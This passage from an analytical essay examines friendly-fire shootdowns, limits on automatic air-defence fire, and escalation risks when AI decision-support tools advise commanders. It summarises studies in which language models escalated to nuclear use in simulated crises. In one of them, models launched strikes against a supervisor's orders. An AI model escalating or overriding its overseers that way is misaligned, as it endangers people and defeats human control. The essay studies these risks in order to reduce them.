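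### The Vincennes in 1988: correct data that the crew misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system had mostly accurate data, unlike the Patriot in the Tornado case.

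The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian code, 6760, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew about the possible threat for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

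The crew began to believe the airliner was an F-14 after a single military IFF signal. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. Another operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

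The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the decision. Rogers had already used some of the time he had by declining to fire at 20 miles, when his adviser wanted to, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to read the altitude.

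Supporters of automation can fairly cite this case. A simple program that compared the spoken reports with the data would have warned the captain that his "diving fighter" was climbing. But a rule that always spares a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would be risky, because an attacker could copy both. Crowe made the same point about codes and air corridors. A warning that makes the crew check again seems safer than an automatic ban on firing. Crowe recommended looking into a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports.

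Warning an aircraft by radio has its own risks. A month earlier, another US ship had ordered a British Airways flight to turn, and the turn brought it close to a second civilian aircraft.

### Shootdowns during the drone attacks of 2024 to 2026

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier's strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, and more drones were reportedly in the air. According to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed and tagged the two jets as "unknown". Someone then misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.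 The jet's two crew members ejected before the cruiser's missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The crew also believed that their IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working. Both had been failing for weeks, and the link had been down for about three hours that evening. The strike group's watch captain did not order a hold on firing until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an earlier order would mainly have protected other aircraft, including a third jet that the ship had targeted. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

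Three days later, on 25 December, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku approached the Russian city of Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. Metal objects hit the aircraft from outside at 5:13 a.m., according to the Kazakh preliminary report described by Turan. The authorities closed the airspace to civilian traffic only eight minutes later. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people, as Trend reports. Preliminary findings point to a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system, according to Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*. Around April 2026, Kazakhstan had finished its expert reviews but was still completing its technical findings.

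The defenders could have reduced this danger without a better classifier. If they had closed the airspace before anyone fired, air-traffic controllers might have sent the flight elsewhere.

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the day after the drone attack that killed the six soldiers. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would mean that a pilot made the mistake. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list all three as friendly-fire losses, but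 this does not establish who fired or why.

A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV found the Kuwait incident perplexing because F-15Es don't look like Iranian aircraft and pilots are supposed to check IFF first. He said that even an aircraft without a working transponder isn't a legitimate target unless it displays hostile intent.

Ukraine lost an F-16 during a mass missile and drone attack in August 2024. A Ukrainian member of parliament alleged that one of the country's own Patriot batteries was responsible, but this was not an official finding.

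These accounts are weak evidence that automation causes such errors, because none attributes the shots to a system in automatic mode. They more strongly suggest that drone attacks make friendly aircraft hard to identify. An automatic system would depend on the same transponders, data links and airspace closures, and could repeat a mistake before anyone noticed.

### Which limits would have helped

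A commander who authorises automatic fire can restrict it in several ways. A weapons-hold default allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The figures in the table are examples, not recommended settings.

| Limit | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Only in a sector away from air corridors | Keeps the system away from most civilian traffic | Aircraft stray, and airports may be close to the target |
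| Time | Only after controllers have cleared the airspace | Protects flights like the one to Grozny | Drones may arrive before the airspace is clear |
| Target type | Only tracks classed as drones | Excludes anything the system recognises as crewed | Gives no protection if the class is wrong |
| Altitude | Only below 1,000 metres | Excludes most aircraft in cruise | Misses higher drones and includes aircraft that are landing |
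| Identification signals | Never at a track that answers IFF | Protects friendly aircraft with working equipment | Transponders fail, and enemies can imitate some codes |
| Weapons-hold default | Manual control unless a commander releases the system | Makes automatic fire the exception | The self-defence exception can be very wide |
| Automatic expiry | Permission ends after 20 minutes | Stops an old permission from applying to new traffic | It may lapse during a raid, or crews may renew it by habit |

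An altitude limit on automatic fire looks especially useful. It would have excluded the Tornado, which was at about 5,500 metres, and the Iranian airliner, at about 4,100. It doesn't depend on a transponder or on a judgment about what the object is. But a 1,000-metre ceiling set for drones would be no use to a Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles, and an enemy who discovers the ceiling will fly drones above it. The defence can still shoot at those drones, but a person would have to approve each shot.

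The weapons-hold default offers less protection than its name suggests. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but it could engage anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and it destroyed the Tornado under that permission. A commander who wants a real restriction has to define what counts as an attack on the battery and how certain the crew must be.

Extra limits, like extra reviewers, add little if they fail for the same reasons. Patriot's checks overlapped because the software used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile. When the crew saw both a missile symbol and no IFF reply, one broken transponder had contributed to both. Area and altitude come from radar measurements, so they complement IFF better than a classification that already depends partly on it.

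Time limits on permission to fire take little effort to impose and should be used more widely. A force could end every sector-wide permission after 20 minutes and return to weapons hold unless a named officer checked the latest flight plans and renewed it. To avoid a gap during a raid, the system could warn that officer five minutes before the permission expires.

### Current practice in Ukraine and at American bases

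Ukrainian drone companies are cautious about automatic attacks on ground targets. Every company that spoke to Air Force Times for an article on the Minab strike leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone maker Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He still wants to reduce the operator's role over time, and thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives where targets are in the open.

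His reasoning suggests that automation should work better against drones in the air, which can't hide under a net. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Delta command system uses battlefield data to train models that identify targets on the ground and in the air. In March 2026 the defence minister announced an AI Defense Center with British support. But recognising an aerial target is different from deciding to shoot it, and the companies' policy on strike drones doesn't settle how much Ukraine's air defences may do by themselves.

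American bases at home face a different mixture of drones. The US government estimates that 350 drone incursions occurred over military installations in 2024, most of them by careless or curious hobbyists. In the earlier formula, *p* is very high for these bases, though destroying a hobby drone usually costs only money. The bigger danger comes from the defender's fire and falling debris.

RAND and the US Army's counter-drone office have held six wargames since 2022. In March 2025 they brought together more than 100 participants from over 30 federal and state agencies to defend Fort Bliss in Texas and the Pearl Harbor base in Hawaii from simulated attacks. Participants often thought that another agency was responsible, but its representative said it wasn't. Rules also differ across the country's around 500 installations. Some base commanders have legal authority to use force against drones,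 while others could face prosecution for doing so, and Pernin suspects that many wouldn't be sure whether to shoot.

Many of the details are classified, and a tabletop discussion can't measure how well a base would defend itself. But the exercise did identify a cause of delay that faster software can't remove, which is uncertainty about who has the authority to fire. A base that has 67 seconds doesn't have time to find out. Forces can settle that question months beforehand, without letting a machine make any decision. Participants also considered sending in National Guard teams, which can deploy within 90 minutes. That would help during a week of incursions but not against the first drone.

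In late September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum on delays in approving counter-drone equipment. A Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer gives its main points. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If an approval authority doesn't act within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Officials may grant interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

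Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concern which lawyers coordinate the reviews, but they also remove a line about coordinating a "fielding review".

The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when a unit may use these systems, so faster approval doesn't authorise a base to switch to automatic fire, and it doesn't resolve the confusion over authority that the wargame revealed. Because drones have improved so quickly, there is a good case against taking months to approve a jammer that has already passed its tests.

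An official who refuses a system must document the reasons and report the refusal to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, but the release describes no such report on the risk to other aircraft when an official approves a system. If officials had to record the risks of approving as well as refusing, a cautious refusal would be easier to defend, and investigators would know what the approver had considered.

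The Pentagon tells the armed services not to repeat a safety review of identical equipment in the same use case unless a significant change has made it riskier, according to a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. This saves work when two bases are alike, but a system that is safe at a remote desert base may not be safe beside a busy runway. If officials treat base defence as a single use case, they could approve the system for use near the runway without testing it around airliners.

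## Preventing a defensive move from being read as an attack

The crews of the Patriot battery and the Vincennes each misread a single aircraft. A government can misread a rival's whole military in much the same way. An AI-DSS that merges satellite images, intercepted messages and troop movements into one warning may leave very little time to notice the mistake.

### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

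In deliberate escalation, leaders increase violence or the threat of it on purpose, for instance by bombing a capital to force a surrender. Accidental escalation starts with an event that no one in authority ordered, such as a missile launching because of a technical fault. In inadvertent escalation, leaders order an action and their forces carry it out correctly, but the other side sees it as more threatening than the leaders intended.

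*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system patrolling a tense border. Soldiers on the other side fire warning shots to keep the patrol away. The system misreads the shots as hostile and recommends returning fire, so the soldiers' warning could start a battle.

Engineers can reduce accidents with locks, tests and better parts. These measures help much less against inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every machine works as designed.

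### Two states that both want to avoid a war

Imagine two rivals, Norland and Merania. One night a faulty pump blows up a fuel depot at Norland's main airbase. Norland's generals suspect sabotage and send 40 aircraft to small airfields around the country so that a single strike can't destroy them all.

Merania's AI-DSS detects the departing aircraft, the fuel trucks that follow them and a surge in radio traffic. In its training data, similar patterns often came before attacks, so it reports "attack preparations" with a confidence score of 92 percent. Merania's commanders take what seem sensible precautions. They send their submarines to sea, because submarines in harbour are easy targets, and switch on their air-defence radars.

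Norland's own system now flags the submarines and the radars. The generals conclude that the explosion was the start of an attack, and they arm the aircraft. Merania's score rises to 97 percent.

Both systems have reported every movement correctly, and a person approved every response. The mistake is about the purpose of the movements, which sensors cannot detect. Merania's software has also counted some evidence twice, because it treats the arming of the aircraft as further proof that Norland planned to attack from the start, when Norland armed them in response to the submarines. A display that put both sides' moves on one timeline would at least give Merania's officers a chance to see that Norland was reacting.

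Governments could mistake defensive moves for attacks long before AI. *AI and Military Decision-Making*, a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Other governments could plausibly have read them as a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. The commentary argues that AI adds pressure because software can produce a warning in seconds, while leaders still need time to work out what it means. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a finding.

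### What an alert is worth in calm times and in a crisis

Suppose a warning system flags 99 percent of real attack preparations and 1 percent of harmless military movements. As with the few launchers among thousands of trucks, how far to trust an alert also depends on how common attacks are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of movements that really precede an attack, then:

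probability of an attack, given an alert = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a system flags 99 percent of attack preparations and 1 percent of harmless movements. If attacks follow one in 1,000 movements, 100,000 movements include 100 attack preparations and 99,900 harmless movements. The system flags 99 of the preparations and 999 of the harmless movements, so only about 9 percent of its alerts are correct. If attacks follow one in 20 of the same number of movements, it flags 4,950 preparations and 950 harmless movements, so about 84 percent of its alerts are correct.

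The two cases use the same software and differ only in *p*. In a crisis, *p* is mostly an assumption, because no country has thousands of comparable crises to count. Officers who believe war is near will find the same alert far more convincing, and they may be right, because attacks become more likely in a crisis.

However, the false-alarm rate *f* also rises in a crisis, because frightened states disperse aircraft, recall crews and fuel ships whether or not they plan to attack. Even if one movement in 20 precedes an attack, an alert will be right only about 21 percent of the time if 20 percent of harmless movements also trigger it. A staff that raised its estimate of *p* but kept the false-alarm rate from peacetime tests would put the probability of attack at 84 percent. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on data from past crises and exercises in which rivals were nervous but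 did not attack.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not detected any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

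An attack seemed likely that month. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov doubted the alert partly because he had a second source and a good idea of what a real attack would look like. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new.

Software could easily apply Petrov's rule about the number of missiles. His distrust of the system would be harder to reproduce, because a confidence score doesn't reflect faults that the developers never found. But Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and one officer's good judgment doesn't show that people usually catch false alarms.

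### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame in which people played the governments in a future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous systems in wide use. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals meant to reduce tension.

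One game can't show how often this would happen, or whether slower systems would have avoided it. The game was also mostly about machines that act, whereas an AI-DSS advises. Still, the game raises a problem that Norland and Merania didn't have. A government that switches its defences to automatic to warn a rival also gives up some of its ability to hold back when the rival responds.

### Language models in simulated crises

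Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, which lets them repeat a crisis many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

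The study scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first. GPT-3.5 escalated most in the neutral scenario, where its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. About 0.2 percent of its actions in that scenario were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 used no nuclear weapons in any scenario, but the model without safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

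Most of the differences between the first and last turns weren't statistically significant. The score also depends heavily on the weights, since 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than 50 percent in a single turn with no pattern the researchers could predict, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model.

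These models are now old, but newer ones have given similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels of escalation.

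| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes outcomes that the models did not choose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

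The study's accident rule occasionally made an action harsher than the model had chosen. Only that model knew, so its opponent could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate attack. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. In some games, a model treated its own accident as an advantage in its written reasoning, because the opponent might now think it was willing to take wild risks.

Threats rarely led opponents to de-escalate, which they did after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But some scenarios strongly discouraged backing down, either by telling the models that allies would defect if they did or by setting a deadline for defeat.

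Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that research has found a pronounced escalation bias in advanced models under time pressure, and they want the Pentagon to test its systems in such conditions. Payne's results support this for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. But Claude's highest level of escalation hardly differed with or without a deadline. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the scenarios themselves. Testing with and without a deadline would still be sensible, since a supplier that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it restrained.

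### How much the advice depends on the question

A commander who asks a model the same question twice may get different advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and gave each version to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

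In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

The average rate of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country the model advised, at 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect real military doctrines, so they don't necessarily show bias. But if analysts used such a model to predict a rival's behaviour, a tendency to expect nuclear threats from certain countries could lead them to assume a higher probability of attack before any warning arrived.

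Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent couldn't retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With an added instruction to reason in English, the rate for the English prompt rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent.

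These launch rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis, because the scenario made launching a sure way to win and stated that the model's leaders expected victory. Four of the models recommended launching in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and scenario. The comparison between languages is more useful. The United States and Japan could give the same model the same facts in English and Japanese and get opposite advice, and a supplier that tested only in English would miss the difference.

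### Whether users can make a model more cautious

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict these models are premature because simple changes make them much less aggressive. They repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by 48 percent.

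The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so a headquarters that uses a language model for planning should probably include it. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved any of their other goals. A model that looks for peaceful explanations may also miss a real attack, so a buyer would need to measure how the instruction changes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

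A model can also be too restrained to be realistic. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Over five turns, it sent armed coast guard vessels, banned oil exports and staged media footage, but it avoided open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin, which is unsurprising because its instructions penalised escalation. Planners who rehearsed against it might underestimate how strongly a real opponent would respond to a defensive deployment.

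### How human players compare

The most direct comparison of human experts and language models involves older models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated teams of players. The teams advised the US president on a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan for China's response. The escalation was accidental, but China might have thought the attack was deliberate.

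GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. By this measure, the more capable models resembled the experts less. Only some of the differences were towards greater aggression. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon to help with targeting.

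The teams played by the models also argued too little. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, and results barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A real team that included a pacifist would disagree more. A staff that asks an AI-DSS to simulate a debate among advisers may therefore get one opinion repeated several times and mistake it for agreement.

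### What simulated play says about advice to commanders

Repeated simulations are good at exposing unstable advice. If a model's advice changes between identical runs, or when somebody adds a deadline, a buyer has found a fault without needing to know the right answer. The rate of nuclear strikes in a game is much less informative, because it depends on the list of options, the penalty for losing and whether anyone dies when the model is wrong.

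The list of options is a particular problem here because it can leave out actions that might stop a misunderstanding. Jensen and colleagues note that the models they tested couldn't choose to ask for more information, consult allies or send a private signal. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation scenarios, the models chose it in 19 percent of answers.

None of these studies measures what a commander does after receiving the advice. A general might reject a recommendation to threaten nuclear use but start to consider it an option. The cadets who resisted wrong advice about aircraft could check it against a guide, but no such guide exists for a rival's intentions. Researchers could measure the effect of AI advice by giving officers the same crisis, randomly assigning them different advice or none, and comparing their decisions. They would also need to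 test the whole product, with its instructions and classified data, because the models in these studies had neither.

### Quiet and reversible steps first

RSIS proposes that armed forces separate internal alerts from moves that a rival can see. Before acting on a warning, leaders would ask whether the response is visible, whether they can reverse it, and whether it creates commitments or narrows their later options. The table applies the first two questions to Merania, and its answers are estimates rather than doctrine.

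| Response to the alert | Can Norland see it? | Can Merania reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call in more analysts | Probably not | Yes |
| Point another satellite at the airfields | Sometimes | Yes |
| Recall crews from leave | Often, from phone and traffic data | Yes, at some cost |
| Send submarines to sea | Yes | Yes, within days |
| Announce a public ultimatum | Yes | Only by losing face |
| Attack the airfields | Yes | No |

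Merania could take the first two steps at once, wait an hour before taking the third, and leave the submarines until it has better evidence. An AI-DSS could help by labelling each option this way, since software that ranks options only by military benefit will tend to put the alarming ones near the top.

A Cold War episode gives some support for holding back visible moves. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert level in response. A secret US review in 1990 concluded that this decision was fortunate, although he hadn't known how worried the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

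Better sensors will weaken this control, because fewer steps will remain private as each side detects more. A recall of crews that nobody would have noticed in 1983 might now appear in phone records, and an AI-DSS is very good at finding such patterns.

### Independent confirmation and political approval

A second sensor is very valuable if its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. Assume again that attacks follow one movement in 1,000, and that both sensors have a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. An alert from the first sensor raises the probability of an attack to 9 percent, and an alert from the second raises it to about 91 percent. If the second sensor detects nothing, the probability falls back to 0.1 percent. The ground radars gave Petrov this kind of check.

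Requiring confirmation would have helped Merania much less, because a second satellite would have correctly confirmed that 40 aircraft had left their base. Merania needed evidence of why they had left, such as whether they carried weapons, whether hospitals were preparing for casualties or whether anything had exploded at the base. A requirement for confirmation should therefore specify evidence about intentions as well as movements. A second report that a language model has written from the same data should not count as confirmation.

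Political leaders may know things that aren't in the software's data, such as that an envoy is due in Norland the next morning. This is a good reason to require their approval for visible moves such as sending submarines to sea. But they have the same weakness as Christo's commanders if they see only a summary and a score. Their briefing should include the best innocent explanation for the rival's behaviour and a list of what their own side did first. Political leaders can also be the ones in a hurry, as they reportedly were before the Minab strike.

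### Human control of nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. The other two are Israel and North Korea. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

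These commitments, like the Senate's proposed ban on AI launch decisions, rule out a machine that launches by itself but don't cover the advice that comes before the decision. A human was in control in 1983 as well, and the danger came from a false satellite warning. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and a leader might have ten of those minutes to decide. If most of what the leader sees in that time comes from software, the state could keep its promise and still start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

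A stronger commitment would require people to check the raw sensor data behind any nuclear warning and forbid a launch based on an AI assessment alone. Other states couldn't verify compliance, but the commitment would still be worth adopting because a state benefits from avoiding its own false alarms whether or not its rivals do the same.

### Hotlines and the US-China channel

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after official messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If Norland had one with Merania, it could explain that its depot had exploded and that it was spreading out its aircraft for safety. But an attacker would say the same thing. Norland would be more convincing if it also did something Merania could check, such as leaving the aircraft unarmed in the open, where satellites can see them.

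A message also has to reach the right people. In 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway that looked like it might be a nuclear missile, and Russian leaders had to judge whether it was a threat. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. An AI-DSS could help by automatically comparing each detection with a list of announced launches and exercises.

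Sometimes the other side does not take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It could be most useful after accidents like those in Payne's games, where only one side knew that an action was unintended. For the channel to work, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, who answers calls at any hour, and what evidence a caller should offer. The same kind of time-stamped logs that investigators need after a mistaken strike could support a claim that software had failed. Without evidence, a rival would have good reason to doubt even a true explanation, because a government could also blame its software for a deliberate probe.

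The channel may do less to prevent inadvertent escalation. When Norland moved its aircraft, no AI system malfunctioned, so neither government would have had an AI incident to report. The two states would need a wider agreement to also explain unusual but intended movements, preferably in advance.

### Does waiting invite a first strike?

Military planners can object that these controls take time, which an attacker will use. If Merania's submarines wait in harbour while analysts look for a second source, Norland may sink them. Israel suffered badly from a mistake of this kind in 1973. Egypt had held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and an Israeli alert that spring had been expensive and apparently needless. When Egypt prepared to attack in October, Israeli intelligence judged until almost the last moment that war was unlikely.

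The objection is right that false reassurance can be as deadly as a false alarm. Whether a state should wait depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *L* the loss from waiting during a real attack and *W* the loss from striking first because of a false alarm. Striking reduces the expected loss only when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*

*L* has to be about ten times as large as *W* at 9 percent, the figure from the calm period. It has to be nearly four times as large at 21 percent, the figure for a crisis in which nervous states set off many false alarms, but only a fifth as large at 84 percent. With nuclear weapons, *W* includes the other side's retaliation, so it is hard to see how *L* could be four times as large unless waiting would leave the state defenceless. This calculation, like the similar one for air defence, is not a legal test.

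But a state can protect itself quickly without attacking quickly. Merania could put its submarine crews aboard within the hour and keep the boats in harbour until it had better evidence. It could also reduce *L* years beforehand by building hardened shelters and spare runways and keeping some submarines always at sea. A surprise attack then couldn't destroy its ability to respond, even if the government spent 20 minutes checking whether the attack was real.

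Dispersal would cause less alarm if states practised it regularly. If Norland's aircraft went to small airfields every month, Merania's system would learn that the move usually isn't preparation for an attack. The drawback, as Israel discovered, is that an attacker can hide real preparations behind a familiar exercise. Advance notice and invited observers reduce that risk but don't remove it.

Some states can't resolve the dilemma by spending more. A small country with all its aircraft on two runways, ten minutes' flight from a hostile neighbour, may not have time to check a second source or make a phone call. Such a country has the best reason to agree in calm periods on rules for announcing movements, because it will have the fewest safe choices once an alert arrives.
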